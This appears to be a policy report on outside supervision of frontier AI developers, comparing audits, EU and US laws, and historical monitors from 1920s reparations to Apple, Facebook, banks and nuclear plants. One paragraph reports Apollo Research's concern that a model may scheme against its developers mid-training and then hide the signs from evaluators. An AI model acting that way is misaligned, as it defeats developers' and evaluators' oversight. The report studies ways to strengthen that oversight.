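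Another safeguard would be an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that inspects accounting firms. It could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. Without such a body, companies that need only a certificate will be tempted to buy the cheapest, and careful auditors will lose business.

The price of an audit is not much of an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they stress how uncertain these estimates are. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit. Qualified auditors are probably harder to find than the money to pay them. The company's safety staff also have to spend time answering the auditors' questions.

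Security is a more serious concern, and auditors have begun to address it. In August 2026 AVERI tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where AVERI could put questions to the model without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing the model's weights. MINT Research reports that the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, while legal agreements and code review account for most of the effort. However, AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and Google's services helped to certify that the enclave was genuine, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. An enclave is also of little use for judging how executives reached a decision. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read sensitive papers on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

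Apollo Research wants outsiders to go further and examine a model's training. According to MINT Research, Apollo argued in July 2026 that a model may start to scheme against its developers partway through training, then hide this or lose the visible signs of it before training ends. Evaluators who test only the final version would miss the change. Under Apollo's proposal, outsiders could examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data, or the developer's response to each warning sign. They would work while training continued and would never delay a release. This would give outsiders a good deal of insight with very little interference, although Apollo hopes to do such assessments itself and so has an interest in the demand for them.

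### Internal audit

An internal audit team can give outside supervisors much of what they need, even though it belongs to the company. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) describes it as the third of three lines of defence against risk. The people who build and sell the product form the first line. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance form the second, which both helps and challenges the first. Internal auditors check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs, and they report to the board of directors rather than to senior management.

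*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how such audits might work. A chief audit executive assesses where the risks are greatest and proposes a plan, usually for the next 12 months, which the board approves. The auditors then examine three kinds of safeguard. At the model level, they check whether tests for dangerous capabilities are valid and whether the filters work. They also check the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of weights. Finally, they check governance, including who may approve a release and whether warnings reach the people who should act on them.

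Governance costs the least to audit and changes the least, while tests of models need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly. But a company that audited only governance could still fool itself. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written procedures before its 2017 data breach but left known weaknesses unrepaired.

Internal audit is attractive because it largely removes the access problem. Its staff already work behind the company's security barriers and can follow an issue for years. Schuett adds that they could receive complaints from whistleblowers and give directors a more accurate picture of the risks than management might. Most large listed companies already have internal audit teams, so AI developers would be copying an established practice.

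Outsiders can then build on the internal auditors' work. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in external specialists for particular reviews. The executive can keep the most sensitive evidence and vouch for the answers that the outsiders receive. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report similarly relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions, and METR did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. Because such answers are only as reliable as the person who gives them, outsiders should inspect some of the evidence themselves, chosen at random, for the same reason that Townsend's lender audits some of his borrowers.

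Audits are usually annual, but AI developers release major models roughly every 110 days, so an audit's findings could be three releases out of date by the next audit. Gomez and colleagues suggest six-to-eight-week reviews after unexpected events, and automated checks where the company can afford them. They also warn that more frequent audits take engineers and safety staff away from other work.

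Senior managers can capture an internal audit team more easily than an outside one, because they influence its budget and its members' careers. Having the team report directly to the board helps only if the directors are willing to stand up to the chief executive. Even a good team normally reports its findings only to the board, so it is on the third rung of the ladder, private comment. The public, which would bear much of the harm from a disaster, doesn't see the findings unless the company decides to publish them.

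AI companies have made few written commitments to involve internal audit or put an executive in charge of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers and gave seven of them 0% for involving internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%. The scores cover written commitments, not practice, so some companies may have auditors whom their policies don't mention, but outsiders can't make use of auditors they don't know about.

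The table compares the three designs.

| | Public supervisor | Private audit | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Documents, meetings, staff and models, by legal right | One system and selected papers at AAL-1; everything at AAL-3 | Everything, in principle |
| Powers | Advise, order changes, delay a launch, revoke a licence | Report; withhold or withdraw a favourable conclusion | Report to the board |
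| Cadence | Constant light monitoring, with occasional deep dives | Weeks at AAL-1, months at AAL-2, years at AAL-3 | Annual plan, with extra reviews after incidents |
| Appointment | Government | Usually the company; accreditation from AAL-2 | The company |
| Pay | Public money or fees from the industry | Usually the company; another source from AAL-3 | The company |

Of the three designs, only the public supervisor doesn't need the company's consent, which is a great advantage if the company has something to hide. But it would take the longest to set up. The designs can be combined, and a government team could save a lot of time by starting with the internal auditors' reports and hiring private specialists for technical tests.

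### What European law compels

The EU's AI Act comes closest to Wills's public supervisor. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires from developers of general-purpose models and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if this information is insufficient, or to investigate Europe-wide risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request source code and access to the model through a software interface or other technical means.

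The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026. A developer that withholds information or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for disobeying.

These powers are strong, but they cover less of the company than Wills's supervisor would see. Articles 91 and 92 provide for requests and evaluations in particular cases. They don't give officials a seat at internal meetings or assign a permanent team to each developer.

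A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the gaps, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Gomez and colleagues explain that its eighth commitment requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories may use employees or outsiders for this. According to AVERI, the Code also requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators enough access, information and time.

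### What American states compel

The laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework that explains how they will manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal deployment. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. In the earlier example, a developer saved $50 million by skipping promised tests. A single $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out, so deterrence has to come mostly from embarrassment and other losses.

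New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety policies and report a serious incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The department has experience supervising banks and insurers from the inside, but the act relies mainly on what developers choose to write down and report, and does not require them to admit an auditor.

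Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, and must publish a summary of the result. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). At the pace of one major release every 110 days, about five will appear between the signing and the first compulsory audit.

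Illinois auditors will have a legal right to examine a developer's internal operations. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists rules on auditor access, record retention, and reporting and publication. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and they face a separate penalty for repeat violations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) adds that employees will have confidential channels for raising safety concerns and will be protected if they use them. These channels could matter as much as the audit, since employees may know of relevant documents that the auditor didn't request.

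A compliance audit is limited by what the company has promised. Illinois requires safety frameworks to address subjects including cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of internal use, but a company can do so with vague commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored the best existing framework at 34% and the median one at 18%. They found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. An auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken such a commitment. The Illinois law could even encourage vague wording, because a precise promise is easier to break, although public criticism of weak frameworks would discourage it.

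California has since passed a law on the auditors themselves. SB 813, one of two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. The scheme will sit under the Government Operations Agency and start on 1 January, according to a statement by the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, published by the California State Senate. The organisations must have suitable expertise. An earlier version of the bill provided for two kinds of audit, one against state law and one against an advanced safety standard, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The second kind would avoid the problem of vague promises, because the standard would come from outside the company.

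AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. Under SB 813 alone, no developer has to let an auditor in or hand over records. The two bills may still help Illinois, because a company that has to hire an auditor starting in 2028 could pick one from California's registry, and the public would have some reason to think the auditor was qualified.

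### The federal government

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make audits compulsory and place the auditors under official control. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply different duties to developers of different sizes and, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. An independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety measures were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

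This is much harder than the auditor's task in Illinois, because the auditor would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, not only whether the company had followed its own policy. A company could therefore no longer protect itself by making vague promises. But the auditor would need a definition of "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues found that every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, so auditors can't simply adopt the companies' definitions.

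Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this kind of scheme, says that under the bill the government would license competing auditors and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable in practice. Competition may produce better tests, but it may also reward leniency when the auditors' customers are the companies they examine. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency only if failures come to light. Common faults will, but an auditor could wrongly approve weak protection against a rare catastrophe for years before anyone noticed. Fathom wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps early, rather than only when a catastrophe is imminent.

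OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. In mid-September, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) still described the bill as a proposal, alongside a second bill that would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Because neither bill had become law, neither gave anyone a right to inspect anything.

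President Donald Trump's administration has so far preferred voluntary access. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give federal agencies a month of access to advanced models before release, while an earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government did not publish the framework for reviewing the models, so outsiders can't easily tell what happens during the reviews. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. Some findings may need to stay secret, such as a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, but the reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear.

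The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 takes the same voluntary approach to companies' internal affairs. Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor or evaluator, combining elements of internal and private audits. The auditor clause could bring outsiders into companies well before the Illinois requirement begins in 2028, including companies that might otherwise have waited. But because the Accord is not a law, it gives auditors no court-enforceable right of access, and a signatory that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would face no legal penalty under it.

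## Controllers and monitors appointed under past settlements

Governments and courts have often appointed an outsider to monitor an organisation they no longer trusted, while leaving it to run itself. In the 1920s, two such outsiders watched the finances of Germany and Austria. Since 2012, American settlements and judgments have placed a monitor at Apple and privacy assessors at Facebook.

### The Agent General in Germany, 1924 to 1930

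Germany owed large reparations after the First World War, and its currency collapsed in 1923. The Dawes Plan, which took effect in September 1924, set new annual payments and created an Agent General for Reparation Payments to handle them. Seymour Parker Gilbert, an American lawyer who had worked at the US Treasury, held the post for almost all of the time it existed.

The plan separated the question of how much money the German government could raise at home from the question of how much could leave the country without wrecking the currency. Earlier negotiators had treated these as one question. Germany met its obligation once it paid marks into Gilbert's account at the German central bank. The creditors wanted pounds and francs, but if Gilbert sold too many marks at once to buy them, the mark would fall. He therefore chaired a Transfer Committee, whose members the Allies' Reparation Commission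 appointed, that decided how much to convert and when. If Germany paid in 100 million marks and the committee judged that only 80 million could safely go abroad, the other 20 million stayed in the account and Germany had still paid in full.

Creditors could also take German goods, which Gilbert paid for in marks, so these payments needed no foreign currency. The plan treated Britain's levy on German imports the same way, according to Hansard (1925), the record of debates in the British Parliament. Creditors could leave their money with Gilbert, too. Hansard records Winston Churchill telling Parliament that about £1.2 million was credited to the United States in Gilbert's books.

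Gilbert could see a great deal. Separate commissioners for the central bank, the railways and the taxes pledged to reparations worked alongside him, as did trustees for railway bonds and industrial debentures. The Online Books Page's *More about Allied Powers (1919- ). Agent General for Reparation Payments* lists them all as contributors to his official reports. But neither he nor they could change the German budget. Gilbert could only criticise it, in reports he presented to the Reparation Commission every six months. Hansard (1926) dates the first three to May 1925, November 1925 and May 1926. By June 1926 the Commission had published the first two in Britain, and a minister expected the third to follow shortly.

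His early reports were cheerful. TIME reported that after the first year he described a balanced budget and a stable mark. In June 1927, according to the newspaper article *Reparations Report* (1927), he warned the German government for the first time that it had to cut its spending and reform its budget methods, though he also praised it for paying loyally and punctually. He repeated the criticism that autumn in a memorandum, which the government published in November with a rebuttal. According to the newspaper article *Dawes Plan*, the government argued that the spending would make Germany more productive and so better able to pay. In December, parliament passed large pay rises for civil servants over his objections.

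German newspapers nevertheless treated Gilbert as a dictator. One headline called one of his reports scandalous, and the right-wing *Deutsche Zeitung* wrote that "our true master is Herr Parker Gilbert", as quoted in TIME's *Germany*. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the *Deutsche Zeitung* credited him with real authority over the budget. He had no formal authority over it, and the pay rises suggest that he had little real authority either.

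Even his veto over transfers gave him no leverage over the government, because a veto gives leverage only over a party that its use would hurt. If the committee blocked a transfer, Germany had already paid and lost nothing, while the creditors went without their money.

Gilbert probably had the most influence through his reports, because Germany borrowed heavily abroad in these years and foreign lenders had good reason to study what he wrote about its finances. Having those readers also gave him a reason to keep quiet at awkward moments. In 1930 the Young Plan replaced the Dawes Plan, and Gilbert's remaining duties passed to the new Bank for International Settlements. His farewell report ran to 350 pages, more than 100 of them scathing. According to TIME, he waited to release it until investors had bought $345 million of Young Plan bonds, so they could not read it before buying. An evaluator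 who finishes a critical report just before an AI company raises money would also have to choose whether to release it before or after investors commit.

The loans also show how a supervisor's main indicator can mislead. Germany paid every instalment on time and the mark held steady, partly because foreign lenders supplied the currency needed for the transfers. After the lending dried up, reparations lasted only until 1931. Gilbert warned about German finances, but the payment record, which his office measured best, looked excellent nearly to the end.

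### The Commissioner-General in Austria, 1922 to 1926

Austria's supervisor had much more control. *The first bailout* (Warnock, 2016) recounts that in 1922 the country was suffering from hyperinflation, and few people were confident that it could survive as an independent state. Its chancellor, Ignaz Seipel, asked the League of Nations for help. Under the Geneva Protocols of 4 October 1922, foreign governments agreed to guarantee a loan, and Austria agreed to balance its budget under a Commissioner-General appointed by the League. *Dismantling Empire* (Deak, 2010) puts the loan at more than 650 million gold crowns, a unit tied to the currency's pre-war value, and says it was to cover the government's budget for two years.

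The League chose Alfred Zimmerman, the mayor of Rotterdam. He worked in Vienna, followed the government's revenue and spending, and reported to the League every month. Gilbert did similar work in Berlin, but Zimmerman also controlled the loan. The Austrian government needed his consent to draw on it, and he released the money as the budget reforms progressed.

If Zimmerman withheld an instalment, Austria, the supervised party, had to find the money elsewhere, and hardly anyone else would lend to it. He could therefore deter the government from writing a bad budget without needing the power to write it himself.

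Deak argues that the financial crisis and the Seipel government's response to it, between 1922 and 1925, finally dismantled the administrative structures of the Habsburg Empire. Zimmerman was still dissatisfied. According to TIME, he told the Austrian public that it had not yet grasped the need for economy and saving. His 19th monthly report complained that the budget showed no surplus, which TIME described as typical of his gloom. He also pressed the Austrians on credit policy, which shows how easily a supervisor with money to release can widen his remit, since a borrower who needs the next instalment is in a poor position to object.

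Newspapers on the left and right attacked the scheme as Western financial colonialism. Many Austrians found one of its political terms, a ban on union with Germany, more humiliating than the controller. TIME reported that the League's Council voted to end Zimmerman's post on 30 June 1926 and congratulated him on the stable new currency, the schilling.

Austria is good evidence that releasing money in stages can change an organisation's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the supervisor caused the change. The loan, the foreign guarantees and the supervision arrived together, and a government that can suddenly pay its bills would have found it easier to stop printing money even without Zimmerman. His power also lasted only as long as Austria needed the money, so a supervisor of this kind would have much less power over a profitable company with willing investors.

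### Where a state differs from a company

The German and Austrian parliaments debated their budgets in public, so Gilbert and Zimmerman mostly added judgment to figures that other people could also examine. A government that disliked their conclusions could use the same figures to dispute them. An AI company's records of its compute, training runs and internal tests are largely private. An outside supervisor therefore has to supply the facts as well as the judgment, and readers who doubt its report have little to check it against. This makes access more important for an AI company's supervisor than it was for Gilbert and Zimmerman.

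Zimmerman could make an instalment depend on a smaller budget deficit because a deficit is a number and everyone knew what reducing it meant. A similar condition on an AI company could cover how much it spends on safety research, but a supervisor has no agreed figure for judging whether a model is safe enough.

The hostility the two men met is a poor guide to how companies would react. Voters had good reason to object to unelected foreigners telling their elected governments how to tax and spend. A company has no voters, and its directors already answer to courts, regulators and shareholders. That weakens the case for leaving a company alone and may make strong powers over it easier to justify than the same powers over a state.

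Companies can escape supervision in ways that a state can't. They can set up a subsidiary, merge or move a project to a partner, whereas Austria had no similar way to move its railways out of the League's reach. A supervisor whose mandate names only the parent company may lose sight of work moved in these ways.

The supervisors' goals were different too. Creditors wanted Germany and Austria to prosper because only a solvent country could repay them. A supervisor protecting public safety at an AI company may sometimes want it to give up a profitable project, and the company has less reason to take that advice than a debtor has to take advice about solvency. In the next two cases, the supervisors wanted each company to act in ways that could cost it money.

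### The monitor at Apple, 2013 to 2015

In July 2013 a federal judge in New York, Denise Cote, found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. The US Justice Department and 33 states, which had brought the case, first asked for a monitor to check Apple's compliance with the whole judgment for ten years. Cote (2014), in *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al*, explains that she would have preferred no monitor, but that Apple had shown no contrition and little evidence of reform. She settled on a two-year term and limited the monitor to assessing Apple's antitrust policies, procedures and training. She wanted her order to "rest as lightly as possible" on Apple's business, as Apple's lawyers reminded the monitor in a letter filed in *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al*.

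The appointment of Apple's monitor is among those that have come closest to minimal interference. His access looked very wide, but he had few powers. He could interview any Apple employee or director on reasonable notice, though they could bring a lawyer, and he could copy any document he needed for his work. He made recommendations and reported every six months to Apple, the plaintiffs and the court. If he found evidence of a violation, he had to pass it to the Justice Department rather than investigate it himself. Apple could object to anything he did, first to the plaintiffs within ten days and then to the judge.

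Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer who had taken part in four earlier monitorships, on 16 October 2013. Within six days he asked to interview directors and senior executives. Apple replied that they were busy and that the case had caused a lot of anger inside the company. It also argued that he should not interview them until 90 days after his appointment, because a clause required him to assess its policies "as they exist 90 days after" that date. Bromwich thought that Apple was using its outside lawyers as a shield, so he wrote to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and later to the whole board. By mid-January he had obtained 13 hours of interviews with 11 people, seven of them lawyers, and 303 pages of documents.

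Apple and Bromwich also disputed his fees. Bromwich proposed to charge $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee, or $1,265 in all, and $1,025 for an antitrust specialist, because antitrust was not his own field. Apple offered $800 for Bromwich and $700 for the specialist. Bromwich answered that his fees were for the government plaintiffs to approve. His first bill, for two weeks, came to $138,432.40. The two sides later agreed in mediation on $1,000 an hour.

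Apple paid its monitor, Bromwich, but did not set his rate, so it couldn't reward him for a lenient report, which is the danger in Tirole's model. But an hourly rate rewards long investigations, and Apple suspected Bromwich of starting early and asking for too much in order to bill more. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015) did not decide whether that was true, but called the arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". A fixed fee set by someone other than the company would avoid both problems, although it would tempt a monitor to do too little.

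### How the courts drew the monitor's limits

Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship and remove Bromwich, and she refused in January 2014. She wrote that the 90 days gave Apple time to improve its policies, and that the monitor was supposed to use that time to learn about the company. She also held that a monitor who could read only documents the company had vetted would be of little use.

Apple then went to the Second Circuit. On 10 February 2014 the court kept the monitor, Bromwich, in place but limited his role by accepting the plaintiffs' own narrow reading of the order (Second Circuit, 2014). He could assess whether Apple's compliance programme was well designed and how Apple explained it to staff, but he could not investigate whether staff were obeying the law. He could request only documents and interviews relevant to those two tasks.

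In May 2015 the appeals court treated these limits as settled and again declined to remove him. The court criticised him for trying to get past Apple's lawyers and for letting the plaintiffs file his written statement alongside their own brief, which made a neutral officer of the court look like an ally of one side. Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the result but put much of the blame on Apple. The company had a quick way to take complaints to the trial judge but mostly didn't use it, and it raised the 90-day dispute with her only when the period was nearly over.

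The courts' limits allowed Bromwich, the supervisor, to look for gaps in training courses but not for new price-fixing schemes. He could have found such a scheme only by chance, though it would have been the most useful thing for him to find.

Apple defended the limits vigorously. Bromwich (2015), in *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor*, describes a dispute over Apple's study of its own antitrust risks. Apple refused to show him the study, citing attorney-client privilege. He offered to accept an account of how the study had changed the compliance programme instead, and believed that Apple had agreed. Apple denied this and sent a vague memo about the process. It had also promised to let him attend any live training session in 2015, but its later plan let him attend four in person and watch two on video, and excluded him from three. He held no interviews between late January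 and May 2015.

Apple also resisted questions about how it had handled antitrust issues when launching its streaming service, Apple Music, even though the answers turned out to reflect well on it. Readers of an outside report should therefore be careful about what they infer from a refusal. The company may be hiding a problem, but its lawyers may equally be refusing out of habit or to avoid setting a precedent for later requests.

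Despite all this, Apple's antitrust programme improved. Apple had no formal antitrust procedures when the monitorship began. Two years later it had a full set, and about 10,000 employees had taken an online course. In a joint letter to the judge (United States, Plaintiff States and Apple, 2015), Apple reported more than 100 interviews and more than 100 recommendations, and said it had adopted nearly all of the recommendations. Neither side wanted to extend the monitor's term. The judge agreed in *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al* (Cote, 2015), and credited the monitorship and her wider order with entirely revamping the programme.

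Bromwich was more guarded. The new procedures were good "at least on paper", he wrote, but Apple had given him no information about how they worked in practice and had finished many too late for him to see them in use. The record supports the claim that a supervisor without a veto can get a reluctant company to rewrite its rules, especially if a judge backs him and can extend his term, but it doesn't show whether Apple's conduct changed.

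The plaintiffs hoped that an insider could fill this gap. Cote's order also created the post of antitrust compliance officer at Apple. The officer would remain after the monitor left and, as an employee, could read the confidential legal papers that he could not. However, she reported to Apple's chief compliance officer, and Bromwich doubted that anyone had really tested her authority. He had recommended that the board's audit committee set her pay, and Apple had objected.

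Apple could comment on drafts of the reports and ask for redactions. In the public version of the last report, notes describe what kind of material many of the redactions removed, such as directors' reactions to the risk study, so readers can tell whether a redaction hides a product plan or a criticism. This practice is worth copying. METR's agreement with Anthropic also allows narrow redactions, and similar notes would make them harder to abuse.

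### The privacy assessments of Facebook

Near the end of the monitorship, Apple hired the accounting firm PwC to review its compliance programme. PwC was already assessing Facebook under a much lighter arrangement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy, and the company accepted an order dated 27 July 2012 in FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (2012). The order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to obtain a report on it from an independent professional at the start and then every two years. The commissioners called these reports "privacy audits" in FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012).

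Facebook chose and hired the assessor. The order required someone qualified, objective and independent who used the profession's accepted methods, according to a 2017 assessment released in 2018 through a freedom of information request (PwC, 2018). The assessor had no power over Facebook beyond its report. The FTC could seek up to $16,000 for each violation of the order, so the maximum penalty depended on how violations were counted. A breach counted once might cost $16,000, a negligible sum for Facebook, while a breach counted separately for each of a million users could in theory cost $16 billion.

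The weakness lay in the method. The contents page of PwC's 2015 assessment lists Facebook's assertions about its privacy programme, the controls meant to make them true, PwC's tests of those controls, and a formal statement by management. In this kind of assessment, management describes its programme and names the controls. The assessor then tests whether each control operates as described and gives an opinion on the programme as a whole. Accountants routinely work this way, and it can reveal a control that exists only on paper. But because the assessor works from management's description, it may never look at a risk that management left out.

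For instance, a company might say it protects users by making every outside app developer accept a rule against selling users' data. An assessor can check 50 developers, find that all 50 accepted the rule, and pass the control. To find out whether any of them then sold the data, the assessor would have to examine the developers' behaviour or the company's records of complaints. In the inspection game, an assessor who checks only acceptance has a high chance of detecting a developer who hasn't accepted the rule, but almost no chance of detecting a sale.

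Something similar happened at Facebook. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data on up to 87 million users through an app on the platform, and Facebook learned of the problem in December 2015. PwC found no issues in its next assessment, which covered February 2015 to February 2017. When journalists exposed the affair in March 2018, privacy campaigners blamed the FTC for relying on the assessment instead of investigating for itself. Much of the copying took place before that assessment began, so PwC could hardly have prevented it. But reviewers who asked what had recently gone wrong, as well as whether the listed controls were working, would have had a good chance of learning about it.

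The FTC then investigated Facebook and accused it of breaking both its privacy promises and the 2012 order (FTC, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of*, 2025). In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order. The assessor must now gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who also reports every quarter to a new privacy committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify that the programme complies, which makes it harder for him to claim ignorance.

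These changes left Facebook in charge of its products. They required the assessor to examine more, reduced the company's control over who the assessor was, and sent the findings to a second group inside the company. An AI company that wanted a credible evaluator could adopt most of these changes by contract before any scandal, much as OpenAI accepted safety terms from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

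The new method seems to have found more problems. In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again, citing gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had identified in the privacy programme. Facebook's parent company, Meta, fought the proposal, and in January 2025 the FTC was still issuing decisions about whether it had the authority to change the order.

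## Examiners and inspectors stationed in banks and nuclear plants

Apple and Facebook got their outside supervisors after the government accused them of breaking the law, but the largest American banks and all operating American nuclear plants have supervisors permanently, even when nobody suspects them of wrongdoing. A resident examiner is a public official assigned full time to one bank, often with a desk there, and a resident inspector does the equivalent job at a nuclear plant. They see a great deal and leave managers to run the business, but their agencies can do much more than publish a critical report.

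### How a team supervises a large bank

Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) describe in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised this supervision after the 2008 financial crisis. They worked there, and explain the system without judging how well it performs.

In early 2016 the New York Fed supervised 12 of the 16 financial companies that the Federal Reserve considered largest and most complex, each with its own team. In 2014 a team averaged about 12 members, plus nine specialists in particular risks, such as loans going bad or cash running out. Financial analysts dealt with the bank's chief financial officer, and other members followed the bank's main lines of business or its governance. A senior officer led the team and met the chief executive and directors.

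The team may request any report the bank produces. It receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on the bank's businesses, risks and controls, and can use the bank's internal reporting systems. Examiners particularly want the papers that managers write for senior executives and directors, because these show what the decision-makers knew. They also hold regular meetings, some without an agenda, and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same question, because conflicting answers may point to a problem. An evaluator at an AI company could similarly ask a safety researcher, a product manager and an executive, each separately, why a model was ready for release.

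To cope with the volume, examiners mostly look for changes since the last report. When something worries them, they hold extra meetings, request special data or test a sample of transactions. They can also open a formal examination, in which they notify the bank, set out their questions in writing, present their conclusions at a meeting and send a report. Formal examinations take longer to start, so teams often prefer a less formal inquiry. In 2014 the teams spent about 60% of their time on routine monitoring and miscellaneous tasks, and 13% on formal examinations of single banks.

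Every year the team identifies the bank's main risks and plans what to monitor and examine. The bank doesn't see the plan, so it can't prepare only the areas examiners will visit. A committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities and discusses the plan with the team twice a year. About half the work covers several banks at once.

### Private findings with public powers behind them

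The bank manages its own risks. If examiners find a weakness in how it does so, they usually write to the board. The mildest letter, a "matter requiring attention", gives the bank a deadline for fixing the problem. A "matter requiring immediate attention" covers urgent dangers, serious breaches of the law and earlier criticisms the bank has neglected. The bank draws up a plan, and the examiners check whether it follows the plan.

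If the bank does too little, the Federal Reserve can negotiate a confidential agreement that often restricts the bank until it has solved the problem. The Fed can also take formal action, such as ordering the bank to stop a practice. If the bank disobeys, the Fed can fine it or limit its growth. Examiners don't have to try milder steps before harsher ones, but their superiors review the serious ones. Eisenbach and colleagues count the actions against the large companies supervised by the New York Fed between January 2011 and November 2014, rounded to the nearest ten.

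| Action | Issued | Still open in November 2014 | Average time to close | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | 1,340 | 660 | 1.4 years | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | 160 | 50 | 1.0 year | No |
| Confidential agreement | 20 | 20 | None closed | No |
| Formal action | 20 | 10 | 0.5 years | Usually |

Nearly 99% of these actions stayed private. The "immediate" matters that banks resolved took a year on average, and those still open were already 1.8 years old on average. A bank can therefore operate for years with a serious weakness known to its supervisors but not to its customers.

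The Federal Reserve also rates each large bank from 1 (best) to 5, usually once a year. The rating is secret, but a poor one can stop a bank from merging or opening branches.

There are two good reasons why bank examiners can't publish their findings. Banks will probably show examiners more if they don't expect it to become public, and a published warning could start the run on deposits that the examiners hoped to prevent. The second reason is much weaker at an AI company, which has no depositors, although a published report on poor security could still help a thief. Unlike bank examiners, who can start a process that ends in a fine, METR has no agency behind it that could punish Anthropic, but it can publish its findings.

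### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The Atomic Energy Commission tested resident inspectors at nuclear sites from 1974 to 1976. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), formally adopted the idea in 1977 and assigned 20 inspectors the following year. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led the programme to grow faster, and by 1981 every operating site had inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Each plant now has at least two.

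A federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, requires the plant to give inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. Once they have passed the security and radiation checks, they must have "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Employees may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. This access is close to the employee-level access that Anthropic promised its evaluators in 2026, but the regulation adds the ban on announcements. An AI company could write a similar ban into its contracts with evaluators, though it would be harder to enforce because a company can usually see which files someone opens on its computers.

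The NRC says that on a typical day its inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbook and watch tests or repairs. They ask employees about safety concerns and check that the plant has found and fixed its problems. They sometimes inspect at night or on weekends, and they give the agency its first assessment of any accident.

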